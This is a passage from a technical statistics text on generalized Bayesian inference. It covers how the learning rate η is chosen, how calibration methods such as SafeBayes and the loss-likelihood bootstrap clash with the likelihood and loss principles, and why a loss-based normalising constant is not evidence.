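The loss principle holds η fixed, but in practice statisticians choose η after considering the data and how they were collected. Suppose a file contains ten heights in centimetres: 160, 160, 165, 165, 170, 170, 175, 175, 180 and 180. They may come from ten people, or from five people whose heights a clerk entered twice. The population's standard deviation σ is 7 cm, and the statistician wants to estimate the mean θ.

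The squared loss adds up to 10(θ − 170)² + 500 in both cases. With a flat prior, the posterior is normal with mean 170 and variance 1/(20η). The sampling variance of the average is σ²/10 for ten people and σ²/5 for five. To make the posterior variance equal to it, she needs

η = 1/(2σ²) for ten people and η = 1/(4σ²) for five.

The 95% intervals are then 170 ± 4.3 and 170 ± 6.1. If she kept the larger η for five people, her 95% interval would contain the true mean only 83% of the time.

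The two losses are identical, so the loss principle requires identical posteriors, and she violates it by choosing η sensibly. She does not violate the likelihood principle, because the two likelihoods are not proportional. If heights are normal, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−10(θ − 170)²/(2σ²)) for ten people and to exp(−5(θ − 170)²/(2σ²)) for five, since each duplicate has probability one given the original. The data favour a mean of 170 over 175 by 12.8 to one in the first case and by 3.6 to one in the second. The full likelihood already reflects the difference between the designs, but the loss does so only when scaled by a suitable η.

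The problem is easier to see if the data arrive in two batches, which by coherence does not change the final posterior. Suppose the first entries for the five people arrive on Monday and the duplicates on Tuesday. On Monday the statistician correctly uses η = 1/(2σ²). Adding the duplicates' losses on Tuesday doubles the precision of her posterior, although she has learned nothing from them. A Bayesian with a full model would multiply by a likelihood of one, leaving her posterior unchanged.

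The loss principle seems to have a serious weakness as a successor to the likelihood principle. A sum of losses counts every entry in the data as new evidence, whereas the likelihood includes how the observations depend on one another.

### Setting η before the data

Some proposals fix η in advance, which preserves the loss principle. Bissiri and colleagues suggest choosing η so that η times the expected loss from one observation equals the expected penalty that the prior puts on values away from its peak. That penalty is log[π(θ̂)/π(θ)], where θ̂ is the peak. For a normal prior, the expected penalty is 1/2, and the expected squared loss is σ², so η = 1/(2σ²). This is the correct value for independent observations, even if they are not normal. But the statistician needs to know σ², which a loss function does not supply.

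Another suggestion is to express the prior as imaginary data. If the prior is proportional to exp(−λl(θ, μ)) and she considers it worth m observations, then each real observation should have weight η = λ/m. She then has to decide how many households her prior opinion is worth, which is easier to think about than an unfamiliar constant. She still has to recognise that ten entries from five people count as five observations.

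More often, statisticians choose η after seeing the data. Neither coherence nor the data alone can determine it, so they have to choose it to serve some further aim.

### Matching confidence intervals

One aim in choosing η is to give posterior intervals their nominal coverage. One option Bissiri and colleagues list is to find a confidence interval for θ by ordinary frequentist methods, then pick the η for which the interval's posterior probability equals its confidence level.

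Choosing the learning rate η to match a confidence bound makes the posterior depend on the sampling distribution, and so on the stopping rule. If a coin gives nine heads and three tails, the squared loss over the twelve tosses is 12(θ − 0.75)² plus a constant, whether the plan was to toss twelve times or to toss until the third tail. The lower 95% confidence bound for θ is 0.47 under the first plan and 0.53 under the second. With a uniform prior, putting 5% of the posterior below these bounds requires η to be about 1.5 and 2.4, respectively. The posterior probability that the coin does not favour heads is then 0.070 under the first plan and 0.031 under the second, almost the same as the p-values of 0.073 and 0.033. The calibrated posterior therefore violates the likelihood principle, as the p-values do.

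Syring and Martin use resampling when no confidence interval is available. They draw many new data sets from the observed values, compute a 95% posterior region from each, and adjust η until 95% of the regions contain the original estimate. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* compared this method with three others on misspecified regression models and found that it tended to have the best coverage. In some examples, however, no method could overcome the misspecification.

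A single η may also fail to give correct coverage for every parameter. In *Sequential Gibbs Posteriors with Applications to Principal Component Analysis*, Winter, Melikechi and Dunson (2023) estimated a mean and a variance together by adding a squared loss for each. When they tuned η so that 95% intervals for the variance had 95% coverage, the intervals for the mean had coverage of 60% for normal data, 35% for skewed normal data and 0% for data from a Gumbel distribution, which describes extreme values. They propose updating the mean first and then the variance given the mean, each with its own η. This brought the coverage for the mean to 95% in all three cases.

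### The loss-likelihood bootstrap

Lyddon and colleagues choose η so that the loss-based posterior carries as much information as the Bayesian bootstrap in large samples. For one parameter, this gives

η = (average curvature of the loss)/(variance of its slope),

both at the best-fitting θ. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct model, the two quantities are equal and η = 1, as in Bayes' theorem. For squared loss, the curvature is 2 and the variance of the slope is 4σ², so η = 1/(2σ²). The derivation assumes independent draws. With each height entered twice, the statistician has to treat a person as one observation with loss 2(x − θ)². The curvature is then 4 and the variance of the slope 16σ², which gives 1/(4σ²). Luo and colleagues similarly match the variance of a loss-based posterior to that of a nonparametric one.

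This method aims for the sandwich variance, which describes how the estimate would vary in repeated samples, but its formula uses only the observed values. Two statisticians with the same incomes and different stopping rules get the same η, so the method can obey the likelihood principle with P as the parameter. It does not obey the loss principle, because it gives η = 0.019 for the scattered counts 1, 2, 3, 10, 14 and η = 1.25 for the clustered counts 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, although their squared losses differ only by a constant.

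Calibrating η also loses batch coherence, the property from which Bissiri and colleagues derived the update. Suppose the scattered counts arrive in two batches, 1, 2, 3 and then 10, 14, and the statistician calibrates η for each batch. With a flat prior, her final posterior for the mean is centred at 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.45. If she calibrates once for all five counts, it is centred at 6 with a standard deviation of 2.28. The single calibration is much more sensible, but it requires her to return to the original prior and set aside her posterior from the first batch.

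Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn (2023), in *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference*, say that no existing method of calibrating these posteriors, including their own, is coherent in this sense. They leave η at 1 and change the loss instead. Their new loss squares the average slope of the old one and divides by an estimate of its variance, so doubling the original loss has no effect. For squared loss, it gives a normal posterior whose standard deviation is the usual standard error. The spread of the data now affects the posterior through the loss, so the loss principle holds again, but the new loss is no longer a sum over observations.

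### SafeBayes

Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen worried instead that an ordinary posterior may keep its probability spread over bad values of θ rather than settle on the best one. This can happen because an average of several wrong distributions can predict better than the best single one. They showed that a small enough η prevents this. To look for one, their SafeBayes algorithm takes each η between 0 and 1, computes a posterior from the first i − 1 observations, averages the log loss for observation i over that posterior, and sums these averages over all i. It then selects the η with the lowest total.

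SafeBayes uses only the data that occurred, so it needs no sampling distribution. But it can violate the weak likelihood principle, because the total loss it minimizes to choose η depends on the order of the observations. Suppose two measurements are normal with variance 1, and the prior for their mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If the measurements are 3 and then 1, SafeBayes selects η = 0.64, and the final posterior mean is 1.12. If they are 1 and then 3, it selects η = 1, and the posterior mean is 1.33, even though the likelihood is the same. Averaging the total losses over all orders would remove this particular violation.

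Other methods also choose η by prediction. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) mentions one that minimises an estimate of the error on new data, and describes the choice of η as a subject of ongoing research. The methods disagree partly because they have different aims. A value that predicts well may not give intervals the right coverage. Readers therefore can't interpret the posterior's width unless a report explains why it used its value of η.

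### Why the normalising constant is not evidence

In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the constant that normalises the posterior has a meaning of its own. It is the probability that the model and prior together gave to the data, and the ratio of two such constants, the Bayes factor, measures how strongly the data favour one model over another. A loss-based posterior has a similar constant,

Z(x) = ∫ π(θ) exp(−ηL(θ, x)) dθ,

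and it is tempting to compare models in the same way.

McAlinn and Takanashi show that adding a term c(x) to the loss leaves the posterior unchanged but multiplies Z by exp(−ηc(x)). Since the update does not determine c(x), two analysts can agree on every posterior and still disagree about the evidence by any factor.

Their example comes from empirical likelihood, which gives each observation a probability pᵢ subject to a moment condition. Some analysts use −Σ log(npᵢ) as the loss, and others use −Σ log pᵢ. The two differ by n log n, which does not involve θ. With 100 observations and η = 1, switching from the first to the second divides Z by 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰. If an analyst used one loss for one model and the other loss for its rival, this factor would outweigh the evidence in the data.

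Subtracting the lowest achievable loss from each model's loss removes the ambiguity but also the information about fit. A model that fits the data closely and one that fits badly would both have a minimum loss of zero. The constant would then measure only how much of the prior lies near the best value of θ.

The objection does not apply to every ratio of this kind. In their study of colon cancer, Bissiri and colleagues compared "this marker has some effect" with "this marker has no effect", using the same partial likelihood for both, so any added c(x) cancels. The posterior does determine their ratio, because the ratio is the factor by which the update changes the odds between the two hypotheses. The ratio still depends on η. They had a good reason to set η = 1 for a partial likelihood, but there is no such reason for most losses.

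McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing models with different losses by scoring their predictions. Each model is used to predict every observation from the ones before it, and the analyst adds up the predictions' scores under a rule such as the log score. A term c(x) in the loss doesn't affect the total because it doesn't affect the posterior. But a posterior for the median alone doesn't yield predictions, so the analyst must also specify a family of distributions for the next household's income, which she had used a loss function to avoid doing.
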